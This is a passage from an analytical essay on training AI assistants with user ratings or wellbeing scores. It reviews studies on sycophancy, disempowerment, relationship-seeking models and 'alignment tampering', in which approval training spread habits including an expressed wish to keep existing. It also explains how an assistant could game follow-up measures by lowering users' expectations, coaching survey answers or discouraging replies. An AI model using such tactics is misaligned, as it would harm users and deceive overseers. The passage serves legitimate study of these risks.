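These experiments did not test a reward based on long-term outcomes. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. None of these researchers trained a leading model to raise a life-satisfaction score or a measure of autonomy.

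### Habits that come with good answers

In all these cases, the harmful behaviour itself earned approval. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how training can also spread a habit that raters don't like.

Developers usually collect approval by asking raters to choose between two answers from the model being trained. The choice shows which answer the rater prefers but not why. If the model's good answers tend to share an irrelevant trait, raters will keep choosing answers with that trait, and training will reinforce it along with the quality. Hahm and colleagues call this *alignment tampering* because the model's own answers shape the data that is supposed to correct it.

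To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model so that, on certain prompts, it gave a good answer containing the word "AI" about half the time and a worse answer without the word the rest of the time. The language model GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar results. After ordinary approval training on these pairs, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

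When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time.

This differs from ordinary reward hacking, where a chatbot that lies about a booking gets its rating because of the lie and would lose it by telling the truth. Here the model would have scored as well or better with GPT-4.1 if it had given the same good answers without the word. The answers also improved, so the raters weren't fooled about their quality. The habit spread because the model seldom gave the raters good answers that didn't contain the word.

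Defences against reward hacking therefore help less than one might hope. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist it. With one, the word still spread to every answer. The other two limited it to 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained model then beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% with the first. The word also spread when the researchers instead used independent reward models that penalised it to pick the best of several answers, because the better answers still contained it.

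The same kind of selection also amplified more worrying habits, such as promoting a brand, making sexist claims and expressing a wish to keep existing. But the researchers had deliberately tied each habit to quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever creates such a link. When they made the answers with and without "AI" about equally good, the word didn't become more common. With a slight difference in quality, picking the best of 16 answers raised its frequency from 11% to 33%.

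For Ruth, the habit might lead her to rely on the assistant. Suppose the assistant's best advice on debt usually came with a suggestion to consult it before every purchase. Raters would choose that advice because it was good, and training would make the suggestion more common too. In Oberman's model, an adviser gains from building reliance only if people who rely on it rate it more highly, but here the suggestion could spread even if they didn't. The company might ask raters about the suggestion, learn that they found it irritating, and wrongly conclude that training would remove it.

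## Do people's ratings reveal what AI does to them?

People sometimes give high ratings to AI conversations that leave them worse off. Researchers can show this by comparing the ratings with what happened to the people, even if nobody has used the ratings in training. To support the further claim that an AI system has learned to exploit this gap, they need to show that optimising for ratings makes the harmful behaviour more common, as the experiments with simulated users did. Four studies of real users give fairly good evidence that ratings miss some harms, but much weaker evidence that AI systems have learned to exploit the gap.

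### Harms that users notice and harms they don't

Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. An assistant could distort Ruth's beliefs by agreeing that her manager is plotting against her, her value judgements by declaring her brother "toxic", and her actions by writing him an angry message that she sends without really meaning it.

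This definition leaves out a person's options and abilities. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS doesn't count as disempowered, and neither does someone who merely defers to an adviser. The definition therefore doesn't cover the worry in republican political theory about living at another person's mercy.

The researchers mostly graded each conversation's potential to cause these distortions. After a small model screened out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on four levels, from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade, which is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale. The table gives the rounded rates of severe potential from the summary of the study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

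| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that the distortion happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

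(The last column can exceed the one before it because it also includes conversations with moderate potential.)

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Actual distortion probably happened more often than the conversations show, because a user who regrets following the assistant's advice may never go back and say so.

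Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had above-average approval. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Some of those users had gone on to end relationships or cancel subscriptions, and most still expressed belief rather than regret.

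Thumbs ratings therefore seem able to register a harm that the user has noticed, but they fail when part of the harm is that the user doesn't notice it. Even the first point is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's own expressions of regret, and someone who tells an assistant "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

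The people who leave ratings also aren't typical users, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Some replies that the researchers' grader classed as disempowering seem harmless. In one invented test conversation, a user who had a report due at five and hadn't eaten by one o'clock asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gave much the same advice but asked which option sounded more doable. The grader counted the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but a user might have preferred it just because they were hungry.

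### Would optimisation make it worse?

Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, the kind of model that supplies the reward in approval training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups. If the model rewarded disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies among those picked should have risen as the groups grew.

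It changed little. The preference model scored the disempowering reply higher in some cases, including the one about the hungry user, but it didn't strongly favour either kind of reply overall. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so a reward based on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might behave differently. Picking the best of 32 replies is also mild optimisation compared with a full training run. The test gives no evidence that training with this preference model would either teach Claude to disempower people or discourage it from doing so.

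The study shows that a measure failed to track its target, but not that a system exploited the failure. Moderate or severe potential did become more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, and the rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. But the rise took several months, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of new models from changes in who left ratings or in how willing people were to discuss personal problems.

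### Following advice without feeling better

A company might expect people to judge advice more accurately once they have tried it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth group talked about hobbies. The instructions to the model differed between the eight groups, for example in whether it received personal information about the user. About 95% of the participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

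In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. More than 60% followed it even when the problem was severe or the advice had high stakes. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

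Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting scores, than people who had discussed hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval that included zero, and wellbeing in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level.

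People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. The gap was larger in the hobby group, where people who followed the chatbot's suggestions improved by 0.17 more than people who didn't. Without the hobby group, a company could easily have credited the advice with the 0.11 difference. Followers also gave higher ratings when asked whether the advice had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale, and this gap was almost identical in the two groups. Perhaps people who are ready to change their lives both take suggestions and feel better for other reasons. Followers may also have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

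So the share of people who follow advice is a poor measure of how much it helps them, and their later opinion of it isn't much better without a comparison group. The trial is again an example of a measure failing, even though nobody trained GPT-4o to get its advice followed.

The trial contains some hints about how a system could do that. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers assigned this at random, so the information probably caused the increase. It also raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05, so influence and benefit increased together here, although personalised advice still did no better than talking about hobbies. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the model flattered them more. This is only a correlation, and a broader measure of sycophancy showed no clear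 link.

The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. It covered a single conversation with one model in one country, and participants reported their own behaviour. A filter also removed harmful replies before anyone saw them. The filter flagged very few, and a later review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the model's messages, but a company can't assume its own assistant would do as well over months with people in crisis.

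### Flattery and warmth as treatments

The other two studies changed people's exposure to a particular kind of AI behaviour and measured the effect on them.

Myra Cheng and colleagues published experiments on flattering models in *Science* in March 2026. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), they found that chatbots tended to agree with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. Anderson and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that flattering models lowered people's *prosocial intentions*, their willingness to act for the good of others, and made them more dependent on the model. Users of flattering models also became less willing to make peace in conflicts with other people.

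If Ruth quarrels with her brother, a flattering assistant could make her feel better that evening but less likely to phone him. Her rating would presumably reflect how she felt that evening. If she also came to depend on the assistant, she would use it more often, and a company that measured retention would also count that as a success.

The results are limited as evidence about wellbeing because people who intend to repair a relationship may not do so, and because some relationships aren't worth repairing. For example, someone who has quarrelled with a violent partner may be right to become less conciliatory.

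The study shows that pleasing behaviour can do harm that an approval score might not record. It is harder to say whether the study shows exploitation. The flattery may come from approval training, as OpenAI suspected of the GPT-4o update, but a model could also learn it from the human writing it imitates. To find the source, researchers can't just observe that today's chatbots flatter people. They would need to compare versions of the same model with and without approval training.

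*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. The researchers used a *steering vector*, a pattern added to a model's internal activity while it runs, and set its strength with a multiplier. They could treat the multiplier like the dose of a drug, producing models that ranged from avoiding any personal bond to actively seeking one.

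People's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.83 percentage points higher among those who talked to relationship-seeking versions than among those who talked to relationship-avoiding versions (interval 3.20 to 8.46). Yet Sharma and colleagues, reviewing the trial, note that it found no discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological or social health. Like Parfit's addict, people wanted more of something that had not measurably helped them.

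The effect was largest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. A mildly clingy AI seems to exploit people's need for company more effectively than an obviously clingy one, so a company checking for this kind of exploitation could miss it. People who were distressed at being separated from the AI also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship, especially if they had used a relationship-seeking version. This fits a cycle in which use creates demand for more use, though Kirk and colleagues describe the evidence for it as associative.

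Behaviour can be as hard to interpret as ratings. Kirk and colleagues recorded whether people said goodbye to the AI, as a possible sign of attachment. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models but also fairly common with the most distant ones, so the average difference between the two ends of the range was not significant. A company that counted goodbyes would have trouble telling attachment from other causes, such as politeness.

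Retention and users' wish for more are therefore doubtful measures of benefit. The researchers chose how relationship-seeking each version was, so the trial doesn't show a system exploiting those measures. But a company that kept whichever version brought users back might end up with the moderately relationship-seeking one.

### Asking people later

If people rate a response before its consequences arrive, the natural remedy is to collect ratings later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive with AI while their expertise gradually declined. Ratings after each use would probably have recorded only the improvement. Waiting can also reveal benefits. The paper cites research in which AI companions reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had some friends.

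Anderson and colleagues propose a wellbeing mode in which they would judge conversations by delayed outcomes, such as less regret, a clearer view of a problem and progress towards the user's goals. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. In every role, the assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

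The proposal includes three kinds of training signal, at very different costs.

- **Signs in a single reply.** A grader checks whether a reply helps the user consider another person's point of view, for example, or keeps sympathy separate from agreement. This is cheap, but researchers would first have to show that such replies lead to better outcomes.
- **Predicted outcomes.** Training uses early predictions of how things will turn out for the user, as described earlier.
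- **Whole histories.** Training favours conversations that ended in less regret over those that ended in more. This needs the least guesswork, but the company has to wait for the outcomes.

Anderson and colleagues mention a technique, *potential-based shaping*, that can stop an assistant from gaining anything by inflating the predictor's output. The company rewards each change in the prediction, rather than a high prediction, and then corrects the total when the real answer arrives. Suppose Ruth's predicted score starts at 18, falls to 17 after a difficult conversation and rises to 21 after a useful one, and in the end she scores 20. The rewards are −1, +4 and −1, which add up to 2. If the assistant had instead inflated the prediction to 30 after the second conversation, the rewards would have been −1, +13 and −10, which also add up to 2. Inflating the prediction doesn't change the total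 as long as Ruth's real answer is used to correct it. But the technique only helps the assistant learn which conversations mattered, and doesn't make her answer a better measure of her life.

Partly for that reason, Anderson and colleagues don't want to rely on one number. They would make truthfulness and users' ability to run their own lives separate training targets, and set explicit limits on manipulation and harm to other people. Companies would disclose each mode's goals and repeat their evaluations after every major update.

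### Objections and replies

One objection is that today's default is popular for good reasons, and that an assistant devoted to people's long-term good would be preachy. Anderson and colleagues reply that they want to add a mode and keep the default, so someone who needs a summary or some code can still use an assistant trained to satisfy them immediately.

Answers collected weeks later are sparse, noisy and possibly biased. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but point out that companies already optimise engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives over time, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a good argument for asking people how they are doing, but a weaker one for training an assistant on their answers. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the wellbeing benefit of personalisation was 0.05, and even with more than 2,000 participants the interval ran from 0.01 to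 0.08. Training on individual answers would require detecting effects of that size among everything else that happens to people in a month.

Following people's lives could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues answer that companies should collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. However, they also want the assistant to notice when a user is losing sleep, growing more distressed or depending on it for ordinary decisions, which requires knowing a lot about the user. The effect of personal information in Luettgau and colleagues' trial suggests that this knowledge would also give the assistant more influence over the user.

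**Paternalism.** Any measure of wellbeing includes contested values, and coaching can become coercive. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the role, see the reasons for any challenge and can leave the mode whenever they like, but they concede that default settings and labels would still steer people. Users can also switch off the coach just when a challenge would help most. It may still be better to let them, since a coach they couldn't switch off would have the kind of power over them that republican theorists object to.

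Some people would rather add features such as reminders and role menus to the product than change the model's training. Anderson and colleagues think these features help but would constantly work against a model trained to please. Williams and colleagues' simulations give some support to that worry, since chatbots in them learned harmful behaviour despite safety examples and an automated judge.

### More time to change the person

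A delayed score is still a proxy measure, and a longer delay gives the assistant more time to change the person who will answer. Suppose Ruth has a life of 6 and an aspiration of 5 in the simplified life-satisfaction score used earlier, 5 + (life − aspiration). A compliment adds 2 points to her score for one evening. Practical help improves her life by 0.2 points a week, and persuading her to expect less lowers her aspiration by 0.3 points a week. All these numbers are invented.

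| What the assistant does | Score that evening | Score after a week | Score after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments her once | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Helps with her job and debts | 6 | 6.2 | 8 |
| Persuades her to expect less | 6 | 6.3 | 9 |

Waiting a week removes the reward for the compliment, which is a real advantage. But it leaves persuasion slightly ahead of help, and waiting ten weeks increases the gap from 0.1 to 1 point. A gap of 0.1 could easily be lost among ordinary variations in Ruth's mood, but a gap of 1 is much more likely to affect training. If persuasion lowered her aspiration by only 0.1 a week, help would be ahead after ten weeks, by 8 to 7. A delay therefore protects Ruth against effects that fade, but it protects her against lasting effects only if real help raises her score faster than persuasion does.

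Regret seems harder to game than satisfaction because it concerns a particular past choice. But people regret a choice only if they come to see it as a mistake, and an assistant that has changed their beliefs or values may prevent that. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who adopted false beliefs mostly had no regrets. That evidence comes from within single conversations, and some of those users may have changed their minds weeks later, which is a reason to ask again later. An assistant trained to minimise regret could also discourage people from taking risks, or reassure them afterwards that they had no better choice.

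Measured progress towards goals depends on which goals the company counts. If Ruth gives up on finding a day job and decides to work on sleeping through the mornings instead, her new goal is easier to reach. Judging the assistant by the goals she named in March has the same drawback as Initial Reward, which also ruled out the music lessons.

A longer horizon can also make it advantageous for an assistant to cultivate reliance, as noted earlier. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that an assistant can make people want its company more without improving their health, though it doesn't show that wanting its company more would raise a wellbeing score.

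Anderson and colleagues propose separate limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. These would help if they worked, but they depend on a definition of manipulation that a system can't learn to get around. Their suggestion that researchers also record outcomes specific to the decision is stronger. An assistant can talk Ruth into feeling better about her debts, but that won't change her bank balance. The balance is a narrow measure, and an assistant rewarded for it alone might encourage her to take on more night shifts, so the balance works best as a check on what she says.

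None of this makes immediate approval a better reward. An assistant trained on thumbs ratings can also change people over months, and nobody would be asking them about it. But the objection does suggest that a company could start asking users about regret and progress now, and use the answers only to check its assistant, not to train it. Training on the answers would reward the assistant for influencing them, and it would have weeks to do so.

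## What could follow-up of the people affected detect?

If a company keeps Ruth's later answers out of training, training doesn't reward her assistant for influencing them, but they can still mislead the company. If the assistant has learned to lower people's expectations because this raised the monthly score, those people will also give higher answers to most other questions about satisfaction. Like every other check on the assistant, follow-up therefore exposes some kinds of gaming and misses others.

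### Keeping a measure out of training

A held-out measure works best when it has little in common with the score used in training. Suppose the company trains on one questionnaire and holds out another, which a separate firm sends at random times. The second questionnaire would expose an assistant that timed its questions to get better answers or entered false numbers in the record, because neither trick affects the second set of answers. It would not expose persuasion, which changes Ruth's answers to both questionnaires. Her bank balance could expose persuasion about her debts, but it doesn't measure how she feels.

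The measure is no longer held out once the company uses it to choose which model to release. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of the assistant, all equally good for users, and tries each on a different group. If chance alone makes the groups' averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the top-scoring version will on average score about 0.19 points too high. Measuring again would remove that error. But if some versions are more persuasive than others, choosing the highest average favours the persuasive ones, and repeating the questionnaire would show the same false gain.

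A company has to act on its results sometimes, but it can limit how much information from them goes into each decision. A pass-or-fail check contributes at most one bit, while picking the best of 20 versions can contribute 4.3 bits. Repeated attempts weaken even a pass-or-fail check. If a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests it again after each of ten useless changes, the chance that it passes at least one of those ten tests is 65%. The company should therefore record every attempt and save a fresh measure for the final decision. It would also need a new check if it followed the proposal by Anderson and colleagues to evaluate with follow-up answers first and train on them later.

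### Measures that should agree

Before looking at the results, the company can write down which measures should change together. If the assistant has helped Ruth find a day job, her satisfaction should rise, she should be sleeping at night and a new employer should be paying her. If only her satisfaction rises, someone should find out why. To check freedom, the company could compare how much control people feel they have with what happens when they try to use an option. Ruth might report complete control and then discover that she can't move her bank payments to other software.

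This check can expose coached answers and lowered expectations, but it misses any harm that no measure covers. The measures can also disagree for harmless reasons. For example, Ruth's balance might fall because she is paying for a nursing course.

Some people seem to give high numbers whatever the question is, so two questionnaires may agree partly for reasons unrelated to people's lives. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. People who gave higher ratings on these questions also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.54 on eight wellbeing scales.

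### Has the person's standard moved?

An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an imaginary person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. King, Murray and colleagues proposed the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), for surveys in which people interpret the same question differently. A company could use the method to compare one person's answers over time.

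Suppose the vignette describes Marta, who works nights, owes three months' pay and sees a friend once a week. Ruth rates Marta's life and her own out of 10.

| When | Marta's life | Ruth's own life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| April, if the assistant lowered her expectations | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| April, if the assistant improved her circumstances | 5 | 8 | +3 |

The description of Marta's life is the same both times, so her life can't have improved. If Ruth's rating of it rises from 5 to 7, Ruth's standard has changed, so the 2-point rise in her rating of her own life may not reflect a real improvement. The vignette distinguishes persuasion from real help, both of which produced a score of 8 in the earlier example about aspirations.

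Using only one vignette can miss a change in how much of the scale Ruth uses. Suppose she rates a hard life 3 and a good life 7 in March, then rates the same lives 5 and 7 in April. If her March and April ratings are related by a straight line, a 5 in March corresponds to a 6 in April. So if her rating of her own life has gone from 5 to 6, nothing suggests that she is better off. A company that used only the good life as a vignette would count the extra point as a gain.

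The method relies on two assumptions, which Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) define in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*. *Response consistency* means that people judge the imaginary person by the standard they apply to themselves. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands the description the same way. An assistant could break the first assumption by persuading Ruth that she in particular expects too much. She would then rate her own life higher but still give Marta a 5, so the check would not detect the persuasion.

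Evidence on the assumptions is mixed. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* reports a fairly easy test, a survey of 846 people in Sydney. In it, 86% put three described lives in the expected order, only 1.4% put them in the wrong order, and the rest rated some of them equally. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* applied a harder test to older adults in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of mobility and cognition. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, and vignette equivalence held within only some countries.

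In the study closest to Ruth's case, Topp and colleagues asked 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 vignettes about health, and 93 of them rated the same vignettes again three to six months later. Agreement between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.55 across the vignettes, where 1 is perfect. Individual ratings rose and fell widely, with standard deviations of roughly 16 to 28 points on a 100-point scale, but the average changed significantly for only three vignettes. They also asked patients to explain their ratings aloud, and found no clear way to tell from the explanations whether a patient's reasoning had changed.

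A shift from 5 to 7 in Ruth's rating alone would therefore prove little, because many patients' ratings moved that far with no assistant persuading them. An average over many users is more informative. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change across 93 people has a standard error of about 2 points, so an average shift of 20 points would be easy to detect. Topp and colleagues, however, doubt that vignettes suit this purpose at all, at least for such patients and the questionnaire they used.

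Calibration questions about circles don't require Ruth to imagine another person's life. But an assistant that lowers her expectations of life presumably won't change how dark a circle looks to her, so the company would still need vignettes about lives to detect that change.

In another method, the *then-test*, people rate their earlier state again by their current standard. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces it to a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues evaluated training meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the training had helped. Howard and colleagues suggested that the participants' standards had changed. If Ruth scored 6 in March and 8 in April, but now gives March an 8 as well, nothing has improved by her current standard. But the test relies on her memory of March,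 which an assistant that talks to her every day could influence.

People's standards also change for ordinary reasons. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes someone who rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10, had a kidney stone, and then rated the same chronic pain 5. To know how much an assistant has changed people's standards, the company needs to compare its users with similar people who don't have the assistant.

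### Comparing users with non-users

A randomly assigned control group shows what would have happened without the intervention. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, among students. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students with the app. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole fall.

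Such a trial can show that an assistant caused a higher score, but not that the score reflects a better life. As Benjamin and colleagues note, random assignment removes differences in how people use a scale only if the treatment doesn't change how they use it. Suppose that with the assistant, average life satisfaction rises by 1.0 and ratings of a fixed vignette rise by 0.7, while without it they rise by 0.2 and 0.1. The apparent benefit is 0.8, but subtracting the vignette changes reduces it to 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

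Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret, even when they follow people for a long time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters, twice, about a year apart. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that chatbots replace human company. But all three were measured in the same survey, so people may also have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated or unhappy.

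The timing of the follow-up also matters. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used the chatbot Replika with people who played word games, and surveyed them again four weeks after the final interview. A delay like this exposes effects that fade but not persuasion that lasts. It also can't distinguish reliance from benefit if people are still using the assistant.

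### Taking the assistant away

In a withdrawal test, volunteers go without the assistant for a time while researchers measure their skills and mood. Suppose users scored 60 out of 100 on a budgeting task before they had the assistant, and six months later they score 90 with it and 50 without it. The assistant adds 40 points to their score, but the fall from 60 to 50 suggests that they have lost some skill. If a control group improved from 60 to 65 through practice, the loss due to the assistant is 15 points.

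Testing people's skill is better than asking them about it, because Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying on AI can lead people to overestimate their competence while learning less.

Mood is harder to interpret. If the assistant had only been producing pleasant feelings, Ruth's mood would fall when she lost access to it, but people also feel worse when they lose a good friend or a useful tool. Her actions over the following weeks, such as whether she phones the people she used to see, may be more informative. A weekend without the assistant would be too short if reliance fades as slowly as in Oberman's example, where it took about 34 rounds to halve. Withdrawing access would also fail to detect lowered expectations, because they could last long after the conversations stopped.

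When used to measure freedom, the test also shows what Ruth would lose if the company closed her account, and therefore how much power the company has over her.

The company should choose at random who takes a break and when. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 108 people had stopped using Character.AI by the second survey, but they had chosen to stop, and people who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue. Comparing the two groups would mix the effects of stopping with earlier differences between them. A break could harm someone who relies on the assistant in a crisis, so the company may have to leave out some of the people it most needs to learn about.

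### Harm to a small group

An average can rise while an assistant seriously harms a few people. Suppose 2% of users lose 3 points and the rest gain 0.1. The average change is

0.02 × (−3) + 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.06 + 0.098,

or a rise of about 0.04. The number of people a trial needs in each arm, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a 5% significance test, is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)².

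With a standard deviation of 2, this gives the following numbers.

| Whom the trial compares | Effect on their average | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| All users, counting only the loss | −0.06 | About 17,400 |
| All users, counting the loss and the gain | +0.04 | About 43,500 |
| A tenth of users that includes everyone harmed | −0.52 | About 230 from that tenth |
| Only the harmed users | −3 | About 7 from that group |

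A larger trial doesn't solve the problem if the company looks only at the average. With 43,500 people in each arm, it would probably find a significant benefit. But if it knew which 2% to look at, it could recruit about 350 ordinary users for each arm and expect seven in each to belong to that group.

Counting people whose scores fall sharply isn't much easier. If changes in individual scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 0.62% of people would lose at least 5 points without the assistant, compared with 0.85% with it. A trial would need about 22,700 people in each arm to detect that difference.

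The company could instead compare many groups separately. If it tested 100 groups at the 5% level, it would expect about five false alarms even if the assistant affected nobody. Using a 0.05% level for each group would reduce these, but would raise the number of harmed people needed in each arm from 7 to about 17. That increase is manageable, but the method works only if one of the groups matches the people being harmed. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to target users who liked red, a group few companies would think of checking. Anderson and colleagues suggest comparing which groups an assistant affirms, challenges or refuses, which might help the company choose which groups to test.

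### Who answers, and at what cost to privacy

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people and 439 of them (37%) again a year later. They applied a statistical correction for drop-out, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why people left. Suppose a company had the same response rate and found that the people who answered had gained 0.5 points on average. If those who didn't answer had lost an average of 0.3 points, the overall gain would be about zero.

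Drop-out can also hide harm to a small group. If harmed users are half as likely as others to answer, their share of the answers falls from 2% to about 1%, and detecting their loss in the average takes roughly four times as many people. A company can reduce the problem by choosing some non-respondents at random and trying hard to reach them. It should also keep following people who stop using the assistant and count them in the group to which it assigned them, so that the result still includes unhappy users who leave.

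Better follow-up usually requires collecting more personal information. To find out whether an assistant harms lonely or indebted people, someone has to know who is lonely or in debt. The company could follow a random sample instead of all its users, have an outside body hold the data, and delete the data when the study ends. It would also have to keep the data from the assistant, which could use it to influence people. Asking for consent protects people, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

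Asking for consent can also change what researchers observe. Researchers in the Replika study asked participants to share their conversations only at the end, because people might have talked differently if they had expected someone to read them. Participants could still refuse, but by then the conversations had already taken place.

### Asking other people

Ruth's brother might notice that she has stopped visiting or talks constantly about her score, even if she hasn't. Reports like his can reveal value capture, withdrawal from other people and growing reliance. Anderson and colleagues cite press accounts in which families described weeks of lost sleep, social withdrawal and increasingly grandiose beliefs before a relative needed emergency help. Those accounts show what relatives can notice in extreme cases, but not how often they would notice milder harm or raise a false alarm.

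Observers can't see how Ruth feels, and they have interests of their own. Her brother may dislike the assistant because she now argues with him, though the arguing could be a sign that she has become more independent. A controlling partner would be a particularly bad judge of her freedom. Asking observers about specific events, such as how often they saw Ruth last month, is probably safer than asking whether she is doing well. The company also needs her permission to contact them, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

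### Asking people who know about the influence

Someone independent could tell Ruth what the assistant has done and ask whether she endorses the result. For example, they could show her that it told her 12 times in March that people in her position expect too much, and that she has since stopped applying for day jobs. If she objects, the company learns something that a satisfaction score would not have shown. This check can expose influence that works only while people are unaware of it, including changes to their preferences that they would have refused.

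A company could estimate how much users' approval of a change in their goals depends on not knowing that an AI influenced it. It could ask all users whether they are happy with the change, but first tell a randomly chosen group about the influence. If 80% of the uninformed users approve and only 50% of the informed ones do, telling people about the influence lowered approval by 30 percentage points. Part of that difference might come from how the company described the influence, so it would have to test more than one neutral wording.

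Approval doesn't prove the influence was acceptable, because the person may already have been persuaded. Bob, for example, would be glad of the conspiracy theories once he believed them. In the choice-blindness experiments, people also gave confident reasons for choices they hadn't made. The company could ask Ruth at the start which changes she would welcome and compare her answer with the one she gives later. If she approves both times, the evidence is stronger, but requiring both approvals would rule out the nudges that Diana was glad of only afterwards.

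### When the assistant can influence the follow-up

An assistant with access to Ruth's email could see a survey invitation and discourage her from answering. It could also prepare her for the questions or treat her better in the week before. Even without access, it may learn of the survey if she mentions it or asks for help with it. If the results never affect training or selection, the assistant isn't rewarded for any of this, but habits it learned while raising the monthly score could still lead it to do these things.

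If the results do affect training, each correction creates a new way to game the measure. Suppose the company rewards the assistant for the difference between Ruth's rating of her own life and her rating of Marta's. If she rates her own life 6 and Marta's 5, the difference is 1. The assistant could raise it to 3 by persuading Ruth that Marta's life is miserable and deserves only a 3, without changing Ruth's life or her rating of it.

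A separate body could choose survey dates at random, contact people through channels the assistant can't access, and change the vignettes each time. It could also ask whether people had discussed their answers with the assistant. These precautions prevent the assistant from preparing people for particular questions, but they can't undo months of influence on how people judge their lives.

Results that don't depend on Ruth's judgement, such as her payroll record, are harder for the AI to influence through conversation. To raise her score on a budgeting test she takes without help, the AI would have to teach her to budget, or at least teach her the kind of budgeting the test covers.

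## What could inspection of the AI and its training detect?

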